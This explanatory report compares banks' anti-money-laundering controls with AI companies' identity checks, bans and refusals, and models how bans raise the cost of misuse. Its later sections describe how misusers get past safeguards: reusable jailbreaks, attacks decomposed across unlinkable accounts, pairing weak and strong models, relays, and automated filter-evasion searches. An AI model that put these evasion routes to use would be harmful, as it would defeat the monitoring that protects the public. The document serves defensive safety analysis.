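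| Customer | No reply | Refused | Offered a company with no ID | Wanted some ID | Wanted certified ID |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low risk | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |

The apparently corrupt consultant was as likely as the low-risk one to be offered an untraceable company. Findley and colleagues also emphasise that agents asked him for certified ID less often, but this is mostly because fewer agents replied to him. Of the agents who replied, 33% asked him for certified ID, compared with 34% for the low-risk consultant. The terrorism version of the email did make agents more careful, though about one email in 18 still produced an offer that required no ID.

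Most of the agents who never replied were not quietly rejecting suspicious customers. When the researchers sent them a harmless question as a check, more than 90% ignored that too. But the terrorism version got 13 percentage points fewer replies than the low-risk one, which probably reflects some screening.

Telling agents about FATF's rules made no clear difference. Mentioning the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, reduced offers without ID from 11.1% to 7.6% in the American sample, but hardly any of these agents started asking for certified documents. Fear of enforcement instead led more of them to avoid the customer by not replying.

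The study has limits. Even the low-risk consultant wanted secrecy, so he wasn't an ordinary customer. The researchers also didn't complete any purchases, so an agent who made an offer by email might still have asked for documents later.

### Ten years later, and at the banks

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after FATF had revised its standards. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of emails led to an offer that required no ID, up from 8.7%, while demands for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of agents, so the decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. Britain had meanwhile created a public register of company owners without verifying the entries, one of which listed the owner as Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

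In a related experiment on banks, researchers set up 12 real companies with different levels of risk and requested accounts from about 12,000 banks and other financial firms (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021, *Behavioral Institutionalism*). They also varied the companies' annual turnover from $500,000 to $30 million. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies, if at all. Higher turnover didn't make much difference either.

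The promise of more business did not seem to sway banks, as it should have if they were knowingly taking risks for profit. Findley and colleagues think fixed routines may better explain the banks' behaviour, because they leave junior staff little room to judge each customer. FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, said similarly in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had often become a box-ticking exercise and had a "100% failure rate".

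### How much criminal money the authorities recover

The United Nations report *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011) put the amount available for laundering through the financial system in 2009 at about $1.6 trillion. It estimated that authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of laundered money, probably around 0.2%. At 0.2%, the total would be about $3.2 billion a year.

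In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), the policy researcher Ronald Pol reached an even lower figure. He estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and cost over a hundred times what authorities recover. A passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) puts the amount recovered at about $3 billion out of $3 trillion, and the cost to businesses at more than $300 billion.

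Pol acknowledges that the data are poor. There are no published accounts of criminal income, and surveys of compliance costs can't easily separate the cost of these rules from the cost of fraud prevention that banks would do anyway. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) cite direct costs of $200 billion to $400 billion a year and estimates that 0.1% to 1.1% of criminal money is recovered. The highest estimate is eleven times the lowest, but even at the highest, criminals keep nearly all the money.

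American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, about 13,000 a day, and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) lists as a common criticism that the vast majority of reports go unused.

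FinCEN's figures for the FBI give a rough idea of how many suspicious activity reports are used. People under FBI investigation in five major programs appeared in about 20,000 of that year's reports, or 0.4% of the total. The share used by any agency must be higher, because 464 agencies can search the reports directly and a report may become useful years later. Still, it would have to be more than 100 times higher for most reports to be used.

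### What the seizure figures leave out

Seizures are a poor measure of a rule meant to discourage crime. The Moneyness blog post *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that anti-money-laundering (AML) rules work partly by forcing criminals into expensive workarounds. A drug dealer who has to pay somebody to disguise the money earns less from each sale, even if the police never find any of it.

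Bank identity and money-laundering rules could pay for themselves by deterring about 5% of crime. On Pol's figures, compliance costs about 10% of criminal income, and Pietschmann and Walker report that drug abuse costs society about twice what traffickers earn. The 5% estimate assumes that other crimes do as much harm relative to the income they generate.

Nobody has shown that bank identity and money-laundering rules deter laundering. Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. That counts against deterrence, but not decisively, because nobody knows what laundering would cost without the rules. The fees that professional launderers charge would be a better test of deterrence than seizures. But fees could also mislead, because some criminals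 respond to tougher rules by spending their cash without laundering it.

The help that reports give investigators is better documented. Nazzari and Reuter accept that the system helps enforce laws against criminal enterprises. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), they cite American findings that reports often add details or supporting evidence to cases against drug traffickers and human smugglers.

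According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that IRS criminal investigators opened in 2025 had at least one bank report connected to the main suspect. This figure can overstate how useful the reports were, because two-thirds of the suspects had a cash transaction report, which a lawful business such as a restaurant can generate every week. Only 11.7% of the cases started because of a bank report, which is a more telling figure. That is still a real contribution, though reports evidently help much more often with cases that investigators are already pursuing.

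### TD Bank's controls on paper

In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. Parts of its compliance program had "appeared adequate on paper", according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). But from January 2018 to April 2024, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, out of its automated monitoring. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

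One of the networks moved over $470 million, mostly in large cash deposits, and gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 moved. The bank filed reports on much of this cash, but FinCEN found that more than 500 of them, covering over $400 million, failed to identify Da Ying Sze, the man behind the deposits, who often brought the cash into branches in bags. Counting the bank's reports would not have revealed this problem.

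The bank knew about its weaknesses because its regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns, yet executives insisted that budgets stay flat from year to year. Employees joked that the bank was an "easy target", according to *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. In another of the schemes, five employees helped launderers by opening accounts and issuing cards for withdrawals in Colombia, and identity checks are of little use when the staff who carry them out are helping the criminals.

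The bank also allowed more than $5 billion in transactions through accounts that it had decided to close but had not yet closed.

TD Bank paid more than $3 billion in penalties to several agencies, and regulators capped its American assets. The case shows that a legal duty and regular inspections don't guarantee compliance, but without them prosecutors would have had no required program against which to judge the bank's conduct and much less power to make it change. It is doubtful whether such penalties deter other banks. Virtually every large American and Western European bank has paid fines for money laundering violations, and research suggests that the fines don't hurt share prices.

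### Customers the bank never meets

A small bank in South Sudan can't send dollars to a supplier in Texas by itself. It opens an account at a large international bank, which makes the payment for it, an arrangement called correspondent banking. The large bank knows the small one, and the payment message normally names the customer sending the money, but the large bank hasn't met that customer or checked their documents. It has to trust the small bank's checks, much as an AI developer has to trust a reseller's.

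The large bank can question unusual payments and examine how the small bank vets its customers. It can also end the relationship, which is often cheaper. Suppose the small bank pays $200,000 a year in fees, and the large bank sees a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 million penalty from the relationship. The expected penalty is $500,000 a year, so the large bank loses money by staying, even if nearly all of the small bank's customers are honest.

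De-risking is bankers' term for dropping whole categories of customers. Global Anticorruption Blog reports that financial institutions commonly cut ties with certain poor countries, and that South Sudan has had trouble getting international finance because it can't meet FATF's standards. Those who lose access include importers and families who rely on money from relatives abroad. Some will turn to cash or informal dealers, which are harder for investigators to monitor.

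Individual customers face the same problem. Reuter gives the examples of a Russian student whose bank closes the account because that is easier than checking money sent from home, and a Somali refugee whose bank won't send money to his family (*Maryland Today's Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*). These examples are compatible with the experiments, in which banks hardly reacted to risk, because a bank can apply a crude rule about nationality or country without judging the individual customer.

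Wrongly closing a bank account can do a lot of damage. Maryland Today describes a retiree called Alida, whose bank closed her account after somebody deposited a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her name. She was probably a victim of identity theft. She couldn't receive her social security payments, and no other bank in Maryland would accept her. A volunteer lawyer got the bank to withdraw its warning and remove her name from two shared databases, but the dispute lasted 16 months and the bank never explained what it had done.

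### How American banks share suspicions

Criminals often spread money over several banks so that no single bank sees the whole pattern. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 security law, lets registered financial institutions share information with one another to identify possible money laundering or terrorism. It also protects them from lawsuits over this sharing if they follow its conditions. AI companies don't have a comparable law that clearly covers sharing information about misuse of their models.

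More than 7,200 institutions had registered to share information by the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. About 65,000 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing. That percentage may understate the importance of sharing, because banks need help with the difficult cases. But legal permission evidently hasn't led banks to share routinely.

A separate provision, section 314(a), lets investigators ask financial institutions whether they have accounts or transactions connected to a suspect. In 2025, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and organisations. They received more than 64,000 matches, about nine per suspect. Investigators must have credible evidence before they ask, so the provision is much narrower than letting every bank see every other bank's list of closed accounts.

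A similar system for AI could help police find the chatbot accounts of someone they already suspect of planning an attack. It would miss accounts opened under false details, and searching people's conversations would be more intrusive than searching for their bank accounts. Police should need stronger evidence, and probably a court order, before a company hands over what the person wrote.

### Which lessons apply to AI companies

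Several proposals would apply the banking model to AI. Egan and Heim draw on it for their plan to make compute providers identify large customers. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, describes how companies could also create risk profiles of the people who use dangerous capabilities, monitor them and send suspicious activity reports to the police. Banks' experience is a good guide to some parts of this and a poor guide to others:

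| | Banks | AI providers | Does the lesson carry over? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to check and report | National law | Mostly company policy | Yes: a written policy proves little about what a company does |
| Outside inspection | Government examiners | No routine inspection of account controls | Yes: checks need somebody to test them |
| Identifiers | Legal names, documents and account numbers | Often only an email address, phone number or card | In part: AI companies would find fewer matches |
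| What the company sees | Who paid whom and how much, but often not why | Requests and answers, unless privacy terms prevent it | No: banks' low success rate doesn't predict AI companies' |
| Undoing the harm | Banks can sometimes freeze and return money | Nobody can take back an answer | No: late detection is worth less |

The experiments with false customers would be easy to adapt to trusted-access programs. Independent testers could submit applications from invented security firms, some with good evidence and others with obvious warning signs, and compare how often each kind was accepted. If the rates were similar, the reviewers would be collecting documents without judging them. The company's leaders should approve the test without warning the reviewers.

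Counting reports or bans would be a bad way to judge AI companies, for the same reason it is a bad way to judge banks. Banks report too much because they are more likely to be punished for failing to file a report than for filing a useless one. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' programs more by results and reserving penalties for serious or systemic failures. That could reduce pointless reporting, but it could also make it easier for other banks to put off fixing their programs, as TD Bank did.

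If a law threatened AI companies with huge penalties for any misuse, they might also de-risk as banks have, dropping small resellers, independent researchers or entire countries instead of checking them. The law could limit this by protecting companies that make reasonable checks and requiring them to give honest customers a reason and an appeal. American banks cannot fully explain some of their decisions to customers, because they may not legally reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. AI companies generally don't face that restriction when they ban somebody.

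The tiny share of criminal money that authorities recover isn't a reliable guide to how well similar controls would work for AI. A payment for furniture looks much the same whether or not the furniture exists, but a request to write malware can reveal its purpose. AI companies therefore have a better chance than banks of recognising some kinds of misuse from a single request. They lose much of this advantage when the user splits the work into harmless-looking requests, or when a defender and an attacker would ask for the same thing.

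Banks have an advantage over AI companies after the event because stolen money can sometimes be recovered. Under a FinCEN program for recovering it, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses in the 2025 fiscal year. Foreign partners froze half of it, and $95.5 million went back to victims that year. A bank can therefore reasonably let a doubtful payment through and report it afterwards. An AI company can do the same with suspected spam or distillation, but it has to decide whether to allow a request that could provide a missing step in making a biological weapon before the model answers.

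## A safety case that counts the delay caused by bans

Researchers know little about how much bank identity rules hinder the criminals who evade them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how much safeguards hinder people who misuse AI. A company could test how long it takes to get harmful help from its model, add the delay caused by bans, and estimate the remaining risk.

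A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an imaginary company whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The company must show that its safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold. Three of the six researchers who wrote this safety case worked at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

The case covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. Covering a criminal group like ShinyHunters would require a separate argument.

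### Measuring the effort

The imaginary company trains its model to refuse harmful requests, filters both requests and answers, and checks users' identities. It suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, then warns and bans those who continue.

To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. The company pays a red team of testers skilled at getting past safeguards to obtain the answers. The testers can reword the requests, split them up and take them in any order. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The company then plots how many requests each tester has fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

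Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the company measures their effect separately. Testers keep their accounts, but the company tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals for each ban. To decide how much time to add, it measures how long another team takes to get new accounts past the identity checks. If each account takes a day on average, a tester who spends 40 days getting 100 answers and would have been banned 20 times gets a total of 60 days.

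The testers can't legally use some criminal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, so experts have to estimate how much time those methods would save. Clymer and colleagues say the company needs to run the ban test only once for each set of identity checks. That doesn't seem often enough, because the delay also depends on the black market. If relays start replacing banned accounts within hours, the old estimate is wrong even though the checks haven't changed.

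*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), an earlier study of image recognition, also measured a defence by the number of accounts an attacker lost. The attacker makes tiny changes to a picture until software misidentifies it. This usually takes a long series of nearly identical pictures, so the defence looked for such series and cancelled the account each time it found one. It couldn't catch anyone who prepared the picture offline. Bans on chatbot users have the same weakness if somebody else has already found a way past the safeguards.

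### From effort to risk

The company next has to estimate how many people the delay would cause to give up. It uses an "uplift model", which compares the expected harm with and without the AI model. Experts estimate four things: the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), how long people persist, and their chance of success after a given time. The risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

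where *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds and *f*(*t*) describes how long people persist. The integral is simply the average chance of success across everyone who tries. Safeguards reduce it by making the same progress take longer. If a novice can use *Q* answers a day, *r* answers take *r*/*Q* days without safeguards and *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days with them, where *E*(*r*) is the time the red team needed, including the time added for bans.

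In a made-up example, ten people a year each start a project that needs 100 answers, and each can use five answers a day. The project takes 20 days without safeguards and 80 days with the 60-day delay from above. Assume 40% of people would persist for 20 days, 5% would persist for 80, and one in ten of those who finish succeeds. Safeguards then reduce the expected number of successful attacks from 0.4 a year to 0.05. If 0.02 would have happened without any AI, the protected model adds 0.03 attacks a year.

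Without bans, the project would take 60 days. If 10% of people would persist that long, the AI model would add 0.08 attacks a year, so bans prevent more than half of the added risk that the other safeguards leave. But this result depends on how many people would give up between day 60 and day 80, which nobody knows. Clymer and colleagues call their version a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters.

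The company keeps testing after release and promises to fix any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk crossed the threshold three months after the safeguards suddenly collapsed, so a month was fast enough. A month would be much too slow for an attack like the mass theft of login details that Google described, which took under six hours. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.

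### Six assumptions and later evidence

The uplift model has six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a company can compensate with pessimistic estimates.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| Novices need at least two weeks to succeed | AI agents may do the work in days |
| The number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year | News of an attack or a new jailbreak may inspire a wave |
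| Attempts are independent | People share jailbreaks and buy accounts from the same suppliers |
| The model affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It may also attract people who would never have tried |
| Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They may ask different questions to avoid detection |
| Novices benefit from only a fixed number of requests a day | Software can use thousands |

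AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one possible approach that developers should adapt. AISI doesn't appear to have published a revised version by November 2026, but later research tests parts of it.

The assumption about identical requests looks especially weak. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes attackers who combine a weak model that never refuses with a strong one that answers innocent-looking questions. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a similar combination on hard hacking exercises. The weaker model solved none of them alone, but solved 37% to 40% when it could delegate parts of the work to a stronger model that didn't know the goal. A red team allowed to split up requests and use other models, as Clymer and colleagues recommend,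 would reveal some of this problem.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time AISI's experts needed to get past some models' safeguards in tests rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. If replacing a banned account takes a day, a single ban would delay such an expert longer than finding a jailbreak would. But none of this research measures how long a ban delays a real misuser. One reason may be that models change quickly, which the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says makes it hard to evaluate safeguards under realistic conditions.

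### The price of a hundred answers

A much simpler model than Clymer and colleagues', invented here for illustration, shows what determines how much bans hinder a misuser. Suppose each harmful request has a probability *p* of ending in a ban before it produces a useful answer, and otherwise succeeds. Requests are independent, and a banned user opens a new account and continues.

Each useful answer takes 1/(1−*p*) requests on average. One of them succeeds and the rest end in bans, so there are *p*/(1−*p*) bans per answer, or *N* × *p*/(1−*p*) for *N* answers. The table shows the time and money needed to get 100 answers if each new account takes a day to get and costs $30, roughly the black-market price of a verified Worldcoin identity.

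| Chance that a request ends in a ban | Average number of bans | Cost of new accounts | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 25 | $750 | 25 days |
| 50% | 100 | $3,000 | 100 days |
| 90% | 900 | $27,000 | 2.5 years |
| 99% | 9,900 | $297,000 | 27 years |

The number of bans rises slowly with *p* at first and then very steeply. Raising *p* from 20% to 30% adds only 18 bans, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 1,000. A novice with just under $30,000 could afford 900 bans but would be unlikely to wait the two and a half years they would take. Twenty-five bans might discourage a casual user but not someone who expects to spend months on the project.

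If the user buys access from a relay that replaces banned accounts at once, bans cause no delay at any value of *p*, and a safety case that counts only time would give them no credit. But the relay still has to pay for the replacement accounts. At a 90% ban rate and $30 per account, it would lose $27,000 on a customer who pays a few dollars for tokens, so it would have a strong reason to find that customer and cut them off. At a 20% ban rate and $1 per account, it would lose only $25 and may not notice. High account prices can therefore make relays police their own customers, provided that the AI company detects the misuse often enough.

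### Where the simple model breaks

Requests aren't independent, because a disguise that works once will often work again. At a 90% ban rate, an attacker is banned nine times on average before getting the first useful answer. If the same disguise then reduces the ban rate to 2%, the attacker gets the other 99 answers with only two more bans. The total is 11 bans, costing $330, instead of the 900 bans and $27,000 expected if requests were independent.

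Reusable disguises exist. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for jailbreaks that work on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as explosives or hacking. For an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, finding one in July 2026 cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol among the 1,500 combinations of techniques they tried. Finding a reusable jailbreak for Grok 4.5, the weakest model, therefore cost about as much as two $30 accounts.

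The provider can learn from experience too. The company in the safety case updates its model and filters daily using the jailbreaks it has discovered, so a disguise may stop working before the user gets the hundredth answer. The provider may also recognise a banned user's next account. Both would raise *p* as the project continues.

If the provider waits for three flags before each ban, a user who makes 900 flagged requests loses only 300 accounts. A user who is banned after the model has answered still has the answer.

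A malicious user may need only one answer. At a 90% ban rate, getting it takes nine bans on average, at a total cost of $270, and one user in ten gets it without losing an account.

Users can also split the work across accounts, which lowers *p* if the monitor relies on an account's history. Suppose the monitor stops 90% of requests when it has the whole project to check but only 20% when it checks each request alone. A user who opened a new account for every request would need about 125 accounts and spend $3,750 instead of $27,000.

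Brown and colleagues found that a standard monitor, at modest false alarm rates, caught nearly all hacking projects split within one conversation but only 20% of those spread over separate accounts. They then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine the suspicious groups. It detected the attacks about 30% earlier than standard monitors, although this advantage shrank as traffic from honest users grew. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the people testing it reused variations of the same ones on several accounts.

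Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. They divided 91 harmful programming tasks into harmless-looking pieces and mixed these with more than 11,000 honest requests for the same pieces. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. On unfamiliar kinds of task, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on their first attempt against every defence that stayed within these limits, and every time if they could retry once.

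One of the defences was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' method, and it blocked almost nothing. The results probably differ mainly because of the honest traffic. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary programming and web tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues hid theirs among honest requests for exactly the same things. Monitoring across accounts should therefore work better for unusual requests than for common ones. Sun and colleagues also let attackers open new accounts and retry freely, and they acknowledge that making either harder could change the result.

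### Whether bans can replace refusals

The simple model uses a single number for *p*, but *p* depends on both refusals and monitoring, which can fail on the same requests. Suppose the AI refuses 90% of harmful requests, the monitor catches 90%, and the user loses an account whenever either happens. If the two fail independently, only 1% of requests get through, and a user collects 9,900 bans in getting 100 answers. If the same disguises get past both, 10% of requests get through and the user collects 900 bans, the same as with no monitor.

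A model and its classifier are likely to fail on the same requests when both judge the same text. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, so a harmful request that Claude fails to recognise may get past them too. They can still catch some of what Claude misses, because they have a different task and may also see the answer. Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers, including monitors that read the model's internal activity, which can be harder to fool than a filter that reads only text.

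Other signals don't depend on how a request looks:

| Signal | Does a good disguise defeat it? | What else can defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's refusal | Yes | Using a more permissive model |
| A classifier reading the same request | Often | Using a provider with weaker filters |
| The account's history | Sometimes | Splitting the work across accounts |
| Payment and network details | No | Relays, stolen cards and stolen keys |
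| Verified identity | No | Recruiting someone else to pass the check |
| A report from a victim or another company | No | Nobody noticing the harm |

Payment and identity details are valuable mainly because they can show which accounts belong together. Sun and colleagues tested a hypothetical monitor that had a record of which answers reached the same person. It stopped every attack without blocking any honest requests. Another monitor could identify exactly what each request provided but tracked each account separately, and it stopped no attacks when every request came from a new account.

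But a provider can't tell from payment and identity details whether a request is harmful. It needs some evidence of misuse before it has a reason to ban anyone, and an attempt that the model refused is often the best evidence it will get.

A refusal can help a provider recognise later misuse. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to polish a status report on what appeared to be the same campaign. Editing a report is an ordinary task, but the earlier request made its purpose much clearer. OpenAI banned the account, although the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

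Refusals also need bans, because a user who can retry without penalty will eventually get past an imperfect refusal. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated search that beat OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5, which took about 800,000 queries and cost roughly $210. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and AISI says repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. If they had lost a $30 account to a ban every 1,000 queries, the search would have cost about $24,000 more. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which is how a provider would notice such a search.

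For harmful requests, account controls mostly depend on robust refusals, and each makes the other more valuable. Doubling the price of an account from $30 to $60 adds $750 to the cost of 100 answers when *p* is 20%, and $27,000 when *p* is 90%. If a reusable disguise reduces *p* to 2%, the same increase adds about $60.

Account controls can replace refusals where the content of the request isn't the problem, as in most distillation. A provider can also withhold a model from people it hasn't vetted, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber. Disguising a request doesn't help users who can't reach the model, even if one answer would have been enough for their purpose. But this restricts access only to abilities that the public models lack.
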